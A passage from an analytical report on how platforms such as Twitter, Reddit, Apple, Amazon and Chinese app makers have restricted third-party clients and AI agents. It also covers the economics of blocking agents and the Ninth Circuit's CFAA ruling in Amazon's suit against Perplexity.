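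Twitter gave no security reason. Its motive was probably commercial, since it earned nothing from advertisements that these users never saw. It had been restricting such apps since 2012, when it capped most new clients at 100,000 users unless they got its permission. Within months of the shutdown, Twitter ended general free access to the API and began charging $100 a month for a basic tier that allowed an app to read 10,000 posts. Both apps closed for good, and Tweetbot's makers built a client for Mastodon, a network for which anyone can run a server.

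Reddit restricted third-party clients by charging for its API. In April 2023 it announced that heavy users of the API would have to pay, and at the end of May it told developers the rate, $0.24 per 1,000 requests from 1 July. Christian Selig, who made the popular client Apollo, calculated that its 7 billion requests a month would cost about $1.7 million, or $20 million a year. That was only about $2.50 a month per user, but Selig had already sold yearly subscriptions at lower prices and had a month to rebuild the business, so he closed the app on 30 June. Relay, another client, introduced a subscription and survived.

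Reddit argued that it could not keep subsidising other companies' businesses. It also objected to AI companies training models on its users' posts without paying, so the owners of small apps were caught up in a dispute that was partly about much larger companies. Both complaints are fair, though the independent apps also kept users away from Reddit's advertising, and Reddit was preparing to go public. Thousands of communities closed in protest for two days or more that June. Reddit kept the price but exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. Before it went public in 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total.

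### Beeper Mini and iMessage

Beeper Mini, released on 5 December 2023, let Android users send and receive messages through Apple's iMessage service. Earlier products had relayed messages through a Mac in a data centre, so users had to trust whoever ran it. Beeper Mini instead reproduced Apple's protocol on the phone, using work by James Gill, a 16-year-old programmer, and messages stayed encrypted from one phone to the other. Without Beeper Mini, a chat between an iPhone and an Android phone usually fell back to unencrypted SMS.

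A device registering with Apple's servers has to supply data derived from Apple hardware. Many Beeper users shared data from a few machines, which made them easy to spot. Apple cut them off on 8 December, saying it had blocked "fake credentials" and that the technique could expose information about users and enable spam and phishing. Beeper restored some service, and Apple disrupted it again. Beeper then asked users to supply registration data from their own Macs, and later from an old, modified iPhone. By the end of the month it had stopped trying to keep up, and the product did not last.

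The spam argument has some merit. If joining iMessage requires an Apple device, a banned spammer has to find another one, whereas software that imitates a device costs almost nothing to copy. Beeper offered to let an agreed outside firm inspect its code, but that would not have stopped a spammer from using the same technique. Apple also had an interest in keeping iMessage exclusive. In emails disclosed in its court case with Epic Games, an Apple executive worried that iMessage on Android would make it easier for iPhone families to buy their children Android phones.

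### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed device attestation for websites. A trusted service on the device, such as Google Play, would give a website signed proof of what software the visitor was using, much as Play Integrity does for Android apps. The engineers wanted to help websites detect fake clicks, bots and cheating in games without tracking people.

Critics of Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal expected websites to turn away any browser or operating system that a trusted service would not vouch for. One of the engineers behind the proposal replied that they did not mean to single out browsers or extensions. They also considered having browsers withhold the service's proof from a small, random share of visits, so that websites could not require it. Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi still opposed the proposal. Google dropped it on 2 November 2023, before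 releasing it, and moved to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps.

The proposal is the clearest case of a platform backing down, and nobody lost any software because of it. It was also public, and other browser makers would have had to accept its effects. Apple had introduced a related system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022 with much less controversy. Those tokens mainly spare people the puzzles that test whether they are human.

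### Software that kept its access

The full uBlock Origin still works in Firefox, which has no plans to drop V2 extensions. Brave, which is built on the same code as Chrome, applies the volunteers' filter lists inside the browser. Gamba and colleagues point out that the same lists therefore do more in one browser than in another. Switching browsers takes a few minutes on a computer, but it helps much less on an iPhone as long as every browser there has to use WebKit.

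Email programs have lasted longer. Thunderbird, which dates from 2004, can read a Gmail account because Gmail supports IMAP, an open protocol for fetching mail. If Google dropped IMAP, its users could move to another provider and still write to everyone they knew, which people who leave iMessage or Twitter can't do. Google has still been able to set conditions for access. In 2022 it stopped most programs from signing in to personal Gmail accounts with just a name and password, and required a method in which the user approves each program on a Google page. Programs that didn't adapt lost access, but the change had a good security reason and well-maintained rivals kept working.

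The limits of email's openness are easier to see from the sender's side. Volunteers used to publish lists of spam sources, with criteria that blocked senders could dispute. Gamba and colleagues describe how large providers replaced these lists with classifiers trained on data that only the providers hold. Inboxes got much cleaner, but small senders lost most of their ways to find out why their mail had disappeared or to object. The closed system was better for users in at least one important respect, which any argument for open access has to take into account.

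Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, has survived because some states' laws back it. A browser or extension sends this signal with each request to indicate that the user does not want her data sold or shared. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. California's privacy rules require the businesses they cover to honour Global Privacy Control, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included its failure to do so. Colorado and several other states have adopted similar requirements, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer such a signal as a built-in setting. Some businesses still don't comply, and where no law backs the signal, businesses can ignore it.

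### What the cases have in common

| Software | What it depended on | What users could fall back on | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad blockers in Chrome | Google's extension interface | Firefox, Brave or a V3 blocker | Works under Google's rules |
| Other engines on iPhones | Apple's permission | Another make of phone | Legal in the EU and Japan; none launched by 20 November |
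| Twitter clients | Twitter's keys | Twitter's own app or website | Closed |
| Reddit clients | Reddit's API and price | Reddit's own app, or a paid client | Mostly closed; a few survive |
| Beeper Mini | Apple's registration servers | SMS or another messaging app | Closed |
| Email programs | Open protocols | Another provider | Works, with stricter sign-in |
| Global Privacy Control | Websites' compliance | State enforcement | Works where the law requires it |

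In most of these cases, the platform changed something the user's software needed, so it never had to argue with her about what she wanted. Gamba and colleagues make this point about Manifest V3, which did not ban any ad blocker or invalidate any filter list. Platforms usually had an at least partly sound reason for the change, and also a commercial interest in it. This makes their motives hard to establish, but the motives may not matter much to users, since Beeper Mini would have stopped working even if Apple's concern about spam had been entirely sincere.

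Gamba and colleagues propose three conditions for users to keep a say over such software. People must be able to do the job with publicly visible information, run it on infrastructure that the platform does not control, and challenge the rules through a formal process. Ad blocking in Firefox meets the first two. The WebKit dispute suggests that the third is weak alone, since the law has favored browser makers for years and they still depend on Apple's approval. California's privacy signal was easier to enforce because the duty is simple, a regulator can test compliance by visiting a website, and the website's operator has few plausible security reasons to refuse.

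Popularity could explain some of the same results. *Privacy vs. Profit* estimates that about 31.5% of internet users have an ad blocker. Google consulted the makers of ad blockers and loosened its limits. Twitter's independent clients had a much smaller share of its users and got no warning. There are too few cases to separate the effect of having many users from the effect of having other browsers to move to.

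### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Tweetbot could not work without Twitter's API, but an AI agent can open the website, read the posts and type a reply, as a person would. To stop it, the platform has to tell it apart from human visitors, and it turns away a customer whenever it mistakes one for an agent. This difficulty is the best reason to expect agents to do better than earlier software. Power Ventures took a similar approach in 2008, using people's own logins to reach Facebook, and Facebook fought it with technical blocks and a lawsuit. But older programs of that kind broke whenever a page changed, while a model that can interpret a new layout often keeps working.

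Gamba and colleagues also suggest that an agent could build and maintain a personal browser for its user, with ad blocking that works as it does in Firefox. If that became cheap, Google's control of Chrome's extension interface would matter less. A personal browser would not help on an iPhone, where it would still have to use WebKit.

Beeper Mini shows the risk of relying too much on imitation. It implemented Apple's protocol correctly but failed because it could not prove that its requests came from Apple hardware. Android apps can already run a similar check on the device, but websites generally cannot, partly because Google withdrew its Web Environment Integrity proposal. An agent's ability to use screens made for people therefore depends on how many services start requiring proof of the device and what proof they accept.

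Platforms will have a stronger security case against agents than Google had against ad blockers, and a court or regulator will find it harder to dismiss. Agents need broader permissions, and they can act as well as read. An ad blocker can block most ads with rules written in advance, which is why uBlock Origin Lite needs so little access. Nobody can write such rules for an agent that must compare hotels, read a confirmation email and pay. A malicious extension might steal a password, while a hijacked agent could use it, with the user's card, before the user noticed.

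The rules for agents may also settle sooner. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December 2025, about a year after releasing it. Anyone can propose changes to the protocol, and its designers discuss them in public. But a board that includes Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI controls the foundation's budget and membership rules, and Gamba and colleagues found no formal seat for users and no way for an affected person to contest a decision. They liken the foundation to the Coalition for Better Ads. The two are similar, but the foundation has less power for now, because anyone can run their own MCP server and an agent with a browser can often do without the protocol.

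These cases show that a platform can end a popular product within days when it controls something the product cannot replace, and that a legal right of access may take years to lead to any working software. They can't be used to estimate how likely a platform is to shut out a given agent, because they are well known as a result of disputes. Password managers, screen readers and download tools have worked on other companies' systems for decades without making news, and some small tools probably disappeared without anyone reporting it.

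## Why platforms block agents, and how the blocks of 2025 and 2026 went

An online shop earns its commission whether a person or an agent places the order, but only a person looks at the advertisements, so the shop has a reason to block even careful and honest agents. Agents also bring real security problems, so a shop that blocks them may be protecting its advertising revenue, its security, or both.

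### The argument that platforms must resist

In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out the commercial argument in detail. They define a superplatform as the main gateway to a wide range of other companies' goods or information, as Google is for web search and Amazon for shopping. They predict that superplatforms will act against agents, but they don't endorse such action.

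Their argument starts with how a gateway makes money. The platform decides what each user sees, so it can sell the most prominent places to advertisers. It also records what users search for and buy, which helps it target ads. Google's advertising revenue reached $264 billion in 2024. This business works only if users look at the platform's own pages.

An agent looks at a platform's pages for its user and can go straight to the product the user asked for, skipping the sponsored results. The agent's maker learns what the user wanted and which offers she turned down, while the platform sees little more than the final order. Lin and colleagues expect that advertisers will eventually pay agent makers instead of platforms for prominence, which would cut platforms' income significantly.

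A platform could build its own agent, but Lin and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Amazon's agent shops and Uber's hails rides, so someone planning a whole trip would still prefer a general agent. A platform could also close its API or charge for it, but an agent that operates the screen doesn't need the API. Lin and colleagues conclude that it may be rational for platforms to interfere with such agents covertly, by changing pages in ways that mislead software but people don't notice.

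The account of how platforms earn money is sound. The evidence that people are starting their shopping elsewhere is also better now than in 2025. Lin and colleagues pointed to Google's share of web searches, which had fallen below 90%, but many things could cause a dip that small. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which online adults in the US and UK ranked ChatGPT third among the tools they used to search for products, after Google and Amazon. This is evidence only about searching, and people may still go to the shop themselves to buy.

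There is less evidence so far for the prediction that platforms would interfere with agents covertly. Platforms have less need to sabotage an agent if they can block it openly. In December 2025, Chinese apps blocked an agent that used the screen within days, and Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks of its launch. Lin and colleagues had expected platforms to struggle to detect agents that use the screen.

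Lin and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that platforms can rely on their data, because a new agent knows little about its user and a platform may have years of her searches and purchases. They reply that this advantage will fade as agents learn from tasks that span many services, and that platforms' data will get worse as more orders arrive through agents. The second is that agents and platforms could divide the work, with the agent finding the product, the platform handling payment and delivery, and the two sharing the revenue. Lin and colleagues agree that this could benefit both, but expect disputes over ranking, customer relationships and money to continue. They describe disruption as "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one", which is weaker than the word "compelled" in their title. Whether a platform resists would then depend on how much it loses and what it gets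 in return.

### When blocking pays

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how these amounts interact. A platform earns a commission *c* on every order, plus advertising revenue *a* if a person rather than an agent places it. If the platform blocks agents, a share *s* of their users order elsewhere, and the rest order on the platform themselves.

For each order that agent users would place, the platform earns *c* if it admits agents and (1 − *s*)(*a* + *c*) on average if it blocks them. Blocking therefore pays when

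(1 − *s*)(*a* + *c*) > *c*, or equivalently *s* < *a*/(*a* + *c*).

With *c* = £2 and *a* = £1, the threshold is one third. The table shows what the platform earns from 100 agent users who each want to place one order.

| Share who leave if blocked | Earnings if the platform admits agents | Earnings if it blocks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | £200 | £240 |
| One third | £200 | £200 |
| 40% | £200 | £180 |

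Blocking is less attractive if agents bring the platform extra orders. If they bring *e* extra orders for each existing one, admitting them earns (1 + *e*)*c*, and the threshold falls to (*a* − *ec*)/(*a* + *c*). With 25 extra orders per 100, blocking pays only if fewer than one sixth of the users leave. With 50, it doesn't pay even if nobody leaves. A fee also lowers the threshold. If there are no extra orders but the agent's maker pays the platform *f* per order, the threshold is (*a* − *f*)/(*a* + *c*), so a fee of £1 would fully replace the lost advertising.

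Little public evidence shows whether shopping agents bring in extra orders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it and that the average purchase exceeds $200 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). A large order brings a large commission, but Muse's users might have bought the same things without it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that US customers who use its own shopping assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't, but this may only be because keen shoppers are more likely to use it. If the assistant does cause the extra spending, Amazon gains more from each user who comes back after a block.

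The share of customers who leave probably depends on how easily they can shop elsewhere. A dominant shop can expect most of them to return. A smaller rival can expect to lose more, and could also pick up customers whom the dominant shop turns away. This fits Herrera's report that Walmart, Best Buy and the shop-software company Shopify welcomed Muse, while Amazon did not. Each shop that admits Muse makes it easier for Muse's users to do without Amazon.

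The model covers only one round of orders. A platform may fear that customers who order through an agent for a year will lose the habit of visiting its site, which would weaken its position in the next negotiation with the agent's maker. It might therefore block agents even if that loses money today. But blocking could become more expensive as people grow attached to their agents. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that agents would handle 10–20% of US online shopping by 2030.

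### The Doubao phone

ByteDance's Doubao phone, made by ZTE under its Nubia brand, went on sale in China on 1 December 2025. According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), a demonstration video showed the phone's assistant comparing prices across shopping apps and booking restaurant tables. The assistant could operate Alibaba's Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which compete with ByteDance's shopping business. The phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $500, and sold out immediately.

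The blocks began within days. *155款App向豆包手机说“不”，智能体为什么翻不过互联网的围墙？*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), reports that WeChat logged users out because of an "abnormal login environment". Taobao, Pinduoduo, the payment app Alipay, the delivery and booking app Meituan and several banks' apps also triggered security checks. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted it in financial apps, games and apps that reward users for activity.

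Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no specific action and that its existing security controls might have been responsible. But its chief executive, Pony Ma, criticised the phone by name at a staff meeting in early 2026, saying it was extremely unsafe and irresponsible to record users' screens and send the images to the cloud. Sacks describes a video that gave users reason to worry because it showed a bank balance both on the phone and on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. ByteDance argued that the assistant acts only on explicit commands, but that does not address complaints about where the images go.

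Others in China thought the dispute was about business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". In 2017 Tencent reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on users' WeChat conversations. That history fits either a concern for privacy or a wish to protect WeChat.

ByteDance consulted app developers before it tried again. Its second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). An app's developer declares which pages the assistant may visit and which actions it may take there. Before each action, a policy module on the phone checks that declaration along with the agent's identity, the phone's security rules and the user's permissions. The operating system enforces the decision, so the assistant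 cannot easily bypass it. By default, the protocol restricts payments, logins, publishing, deletion and changes to permissions.

Developers had 30 days to respond. After that, ByteDance would gradually start operating the apps of those who had not refused, although they could still refuse later. Before the deadline, the phone could operate little besides ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance's team said the assistant had done nothing in the game, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

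By mid-October a large part of China's internet industry had rejected the Doubao phone. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counted 151 apps on ByteDance's list of those that refused, while 钛媒体 counted 155. By Yicai's count, 65 belonged to Tencent and its affiliates, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the short-video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan, together three quarters of the list.

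ByteDance's list doesn't include reasons, but some of the names suggest them. China Merchants Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China refused, and banks have much more to fear from fraud than from lost advertising. DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, AI assistants that compete with Doubao, also refused. Their developers may not want them to become Doubao's tools. JD.com was not on the list, and Baidu had refused only for its map app. Someone at Baidu told the magazine *Caijing* that the phone had not sold enough for the company to deal with it yet. This suggests that some developers who stayed silent have postponed the decision and may refuse if the phone becomes popular.

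SAEP also allows partial refusals. Taobao could have let the assistant search for products while keeping it away from payments and order history, but the list shows that Taobao refused it altogether. This weakly suggests a commercial motive, since SAEP already restricts the most dangerous actions by default. However, even a product search sends images of the screen to ByteDance, and Alibaba may not trust ByteDance to enforce its own rules. Whatever the motive, the phone's owner cannot overrule the refusal, even if she has agreed to everything.

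### StepFun's agreed integrations

StepFun, a smaller Chinese AI company, instead chose structured integration for its phone agent, Amoo. The agent uses the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other. StepFun's device brand presented Amoo on 13 October 2026 with the STEPX Neo, a phone priced from 3,999 yuan. StepFun announced nearly 100 partner companies and products, including Alipay, Tencent, Meituan and even ByteDance's video editor, Jianying.

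Tencent, Alipay and Meituan had all refused Doubao. 钛媒体 attributes the difference mainly to the method, because structured integration lets developers control what the agent sees. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the second Doubao phone also prefers agreed integrations and uses the screen only as a fallback. ByteDance is also a much more dangerous competitor to Tencent and Alibaba than StepFun is. A better test would be how Tencent treats a small company whose agent reads the screen, or a ByteDance agent that never does.

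The number of partners is also a poor measure of what Amoo can do, since each partner may offer only a few functions. StepFun gained access by letting the platforms limit it, which is a reasonable trade for a company that would otherwise have none. A user who wants an agent to compare all the offers on Taobao may still be better off with the Doubao phone's original method, if Taobao would allow it.

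### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched Muse, an agent that could shop at Amazon, on 8 September 2026. Amazon began blocking it on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon was already suing Perplexity over a similar agent.

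Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that apps which shop for customers should "operate openly" and accept a company's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders on behalf of restaurants. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also said that Muse scraped account data and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so that customers saw products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

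TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that Amazon's statements partly contradict Meta's assurance that Muse never sees passwords. Both companies could be right, because Meta's system stores the passwords even if Muse never sees them. Meta did not respond to questions about the block from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. The following month, Zuckerberg said of shops in general that not everyone wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with companies on terms that made sense for them.

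Amazon works with outside AI companies even as it tries to block some of their shopping agents. It announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) reports that by September it was testing a service for placing advertisements in ChatGPT. TechSpot reported the same month that Amazon was also working to block shopping agents from OpenAI and Google. On 23 September, three days after it blocked Muse, Amazon announced a plugin that brings sellers' data and advice into Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). The plugin serves merchants through a connection that Amazon designed, whereas an agent shopping for customers would bypass advertisements that those merchants pay for.

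Amazon also has its own assistant to promote. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. Jassy told investors that he expected to work with general agents eventually, but that Alexa would be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon". He called outside agents "still not great" and said they had not caused that quarter's disappointing advertising growth. If few customers use outside agents, as he says, admitting them would cost Amazon little now, so he is probably more concerned about what happens once those agents improve.

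In November Jassy said Amazon might admit outside agents in return for a "fair exchange of value". *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on 25 November that the two companies had met several times. People familiar with the talks said advertising and search results were two major issues. Amazon was worried about losing advertising revenue, about the quality of the results Muse would show, and about its relationship with customers. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue. That percentage probably understates how much advertising matters to Amazon's profit, because showing an advertisement costs much less than delivering a parcel.

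A deal might restore Muse's access but make Muse less loyal to users. If Amazon requires Muse to show sponsored products or keep Amazon's ranking, users will be able to shop there through Muse again, but they will face some of the influence that Muse had let them avoid. A flat fee per order would be better for them if Meta charged it openly and did not let it affect which shop Muse recommends.

### Weighing the security case

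Stored passwords are a serious risk. An Amazon login gives access to a customer's addresses, order history and saved cards, and a company that holds millions of logins is an obvious target. Even if Muse's language model never sees the passwords, someone who broke into Meta's storage might. But Amazon could reduce this risk by letting customers approve an agent on an Amazon page, with limits on what the agent may do, as Google did for email programs. The agent would then need no password. If Amazon refuses to offer this, its complaint about passwords becomes less credible.

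The case against sending data to the cloud is strongest for messaging apps, because the phone's owner can accept the risk for herself but not for the friends whose messages appear on her screen. It is much weaker for product pages that anyone can see. A shop could allow agents on those pages and still keep them out of customers' accounts.

Mistaken payments raise the question of who should bear the loss. If a customer denies having approved a transfer, her bank needs to be able to tell whether she, her agent or a thief made it. Chinese banks said they could not tell with the Doubao phone. Shops face a milder version of this problem with returns and disputed orders. Muse and SAEP both have some protections, such as Muse's requests for confirmation and SAEP's default payment limits. But a confirmation doesn't help much if the agent misdescribes the purchase and the user believes it.

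Amazon's best complaint is that Muse does not identify itself, which makes bad orders hard to trace. Meta could easily fix this by signing Muse's requests, but that would also make Muse easier to block. The obvious bargain is that Meta identifies Muse and Amazon promises not to use the signature to exclude it. But Hendrickson's statement is incompatible with such a promise, because it treats participation as entirely the shop's decision.

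Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing protection from exclusion by asking whether a restriction is narrow and addresses a risk the platform can demonstrate, or is broad, hidden from users and harmful to competing agents while the platform exempts its own. Amazon told users what it was doing, but its block was broad, and it published no figures on fraud or mistaken orders to support it. Such figures would help show whether the block addressed a real risk, especially if they compared Muse's orders with those that customers placed themselves.

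Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's own agent, easily meets Amazon's security conditions inside its store because Amazon already holds the customer's password and card. That is a real difference from outside agents, not evidence of bias. Buy for Me is a fairer comparison because it sends Amazon's agent to other companies' shops. Hendrickson's standard would require it to identify itself to those shops and stay away from any that object. Forrester notes that in March 2026 Amazon added a way for merchants to "intentionally" send it their products for Shop Direct, the programme that includes Buy for Me. This suggests Amazon had listed some merchants' products before they asked it to, which would be close to what it accuses Meta of doing.

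Security alone is probably enough reason to block agents from banks and private messages, but it is not enough reason to block them from Amazon's product pages. People close to the talks describe them as mostly a negotiation over money and control. The terms of a deal would be better evidence. If Amazon admits Muse in return for payment while Meta keeps storing passwords, passwords were not the main obstacle. If Amazon asks only for a safer login and a signature on each request, its stated reasons will be much more credible.

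## Whether a user may lawfully let an agent in

Amazon is negotiating with Meta over Muse, but in November 2025 it sued Perplexity over a similar agent. Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking an anti-hacking law because its agent kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. The customers had asked the agent to enter their accounts. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon's argument would probably fail. The ruling protects agents that run in the user's own browser from this kind of lawsuit, but it does not require Amazon to serve them.

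### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, carries criminal penalties and also lets a company sue an intruder for damages. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. The company must also prove that the defendant obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

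Access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or a database. Authorisation, the subject of most earlier disputes, means permission to enter. Loss is often the easiest part for a large company to prove, because it may spend $5,000 on the investigation alone. According to *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, Amazon cited its investigative costs in the Perplexity case.

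A customer holds the password to an online account, but the company owns the servers, and the two may disagree about whether an agent can use the account.

### Power Ventures, Van Buren and hiQ

Power Ventures ran a website that used its users' logins to bring their social networks together on one page. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because once Facebook had revoked its permission, Power needed authorisation from Facebook as well as from the users. If the same rule applied to every AI agent, a platform could make an agent's access unlawful by sending its maker a letter, even if the user had given permission.

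The Supreme Court read the CFAA more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the system, whatever his purpose. It warned that a broader reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It did not decide whether limits on access must be technical, like a password, or can also be set by contract.

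In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorisation. An agent that compares prices without logging in therefore has a good defence under the CFAA wherever it runs. The risk begins when the agent logs in to an account to see the prices offered to that user or to pay.

But hiQ eventually lost to LinkedIn. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping its pages and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

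### From the lawsuit to the September order

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed when the Assistant was running. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

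On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access. Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts without Amazon's permission. Her order barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order just before it was due to take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

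At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. That analogy would have helped Amazon. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

On 4 August, the appeals court vacated the injunction against Perplexity in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over how "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

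The lawsuit continues in the trial court. Constantin reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on what those servers do.

### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

The court's reasoning about access has four steps:

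1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be, so someone else must be doing the accessing.
2. To access a computer is to enter it.
3. Only the browser on the customer's own computer communicates with Amazon's servers. It loads a page, and the Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. At no point do Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's.
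4. The customer therefore enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity sees her screen and sends directions, but on these facts that does not amount to entering.

The court said a brief from the digital rights group EFF described the system "most clearly". The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity break in.

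The fourth step is the most open to dispute. A customer may type only "buy me toilet paper", and Perplexity's servers then direct the navigation. Amazon argued that this made Perplexity much more than the supplier of a passive browser feature. The objection is stronger under the California law, which also covers anyone who causes access. The court acknowledged that this law is broader but held that the claim failed for the same reason. One could reasonably think that a company choosing each click causes at least some of the access.

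The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It observed that the 2016 judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analysed authorisation. It also relied on a factual difference, which was that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which concerned a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but Perplexity's servers likewise have no direct contact with the website.

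The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough to authorise entry, because it found that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers. If a later court finds that an agent's maker did enter a platform's computers, *Power Ventures* still applies.

An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money could not repair. As part of its evidence, Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Cooley reports that the court found this weak and abstract, and that Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince it either. How well the Assistant shops is mainly a matter for the customer who chose it. Amazon is poorly placed to object on her behalf, because it sells advertisers access to her attention. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

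The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not consider whether Amazon had proved its loss and decided only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. The opinion covers "access" under the two computer laws and takes no position on other claims, such as torts (civil wrongs outside contract). The ruling binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit's region, but the Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule on the question, and other courts will probably consult its reasoning.

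### Agents that run on their makers' machines

When Muse shops, the virtual machine that contacts the shop belongs to Meta, not the user, so the third step of the court's reasoning does not hold. The court expressly left open whether a company's control over its agent could amount to entering a website's servers. Cooley warns that agents that do not go through the user's computer carry more risk.

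| Where the agent runs | What contacts the shop | What the reasoning implies under the CFAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's browser, as with Comet | The user's computer | The user accesses the shop |
| An app on the user's phone, with instructions from the maker's servers | The user's phone | Probably the same |
| A remote machine, as with Muse | The maker's computer | Unsettled; the maker may be the one accessing it |

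The rest of the court's reasoning still helps the makers of remote agents. Like the Assistant, Muse is a tool, and its user starts the task. If Meta were the intruder, its users might be accomplices, a result the court wanted to avoid. A court might therefore treat the virtual machine as a computer that Meta lends to the user.

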